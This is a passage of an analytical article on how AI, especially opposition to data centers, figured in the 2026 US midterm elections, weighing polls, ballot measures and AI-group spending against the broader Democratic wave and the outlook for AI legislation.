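These votes are the election's clearest evidence of public opinion, because people were deciding the question itself rather than choosing between candidates. But they are less representative than the total suggests. Local measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already organized, often against a particular project, so the 41 places were probably more hostile than the average town. The University of Massachusetts poll, which avoids that problem, found a 65 percent majority.

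Democrats who had taken hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans had long governed all three states, which have heavy data center construction. Hashim cited a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the country's planned data center expansion. If that happened, local opposition to data centers would slow AI companies more than any frontier-model law in force.

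### Separating AI from the Democratic wave

The law firm WilmerHale's count put Democrats ahead of Republicans 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue among many. It lists jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as topics on which candidates of both parties campaigned, but does not list catastrophic risk.

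Hashim judged that AI did not decide people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. The results support this view, since a candidate's party predicted the outcome much better than which AI group backed the candidate. The best example is the Florida district where the industry's network backed the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as Democrats did in most close races that night.

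*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reported what looks like better evidence for an AI effect. The advocacy group Climate Power said its exit poll, by Hart Research, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so the lead on data centers may mostly reflect general dislike of Republicans.

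Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack. But the candidates who used the subject may have been in harder races to begin with. A fair test would compare candidates in similar districts.

AI probably affected votes indirectly, through electricity prices, jobs and distrust of wealthy donors. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argued that AI was connected to the issues that determined votes, including the economy and corruption. CBS News (2026) also found that economic issues had hurt Republicans. Most polls will record a voter who blames a data center for a higher bill as worried about the cost of living, so a count of people who name AI will miss that voter. No published figure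 shows how many such voters there were.

### What the results mean for Republicans who favor AI rules

The losses of Republicans backed by Public First set back its plan to build support for AI rules in both parties, but they are weak evidence that supporting such rules hurts Republican candidates. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, as Stan noted, so opposing regulation did not reliably help candidates win either. Rhett Marques lost in Alabama even though legislators had redrawn the district to favor his party.

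The primaries are more encouraging for these Republicans. Public First spent $960,000 to support Marques and also backed Ricketts, and both won their party's nomination. Money from an AI safety network evidently did not disqualify a candidate with Republican primary voters, though many may not have known its source.

CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican politician can therefore take up the issue without offending the party's voters, but one who ignores it will not lose many of them to a Democrat. So candidates are free to support AI rules but face little pressure to do so, except in a primary, where voters can punish a politician without helping the other party.

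The new Congress will have fewer Republicans, and some of those leaving had resisted the coalition. Susan Collins, one of the moratorium's firmest Republican opponents by the final night, lost despite the industry's help. But those who remain will have more influence over whether a bill passes. With 55 or 56 Democratic senators, supporters of an AI bill will need four or five Republicans to reach 60 votes, compared with 13 in the outgoing Senate. Josh Hawley could be one of them.

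Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, partly because members will fear Leading the Future less. That forecast assumes that Democrats agree among themselves and that Trump signs the bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 or 12 Republican senators instead of four or five, and two-thirds of the House. Leading the Future has $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.
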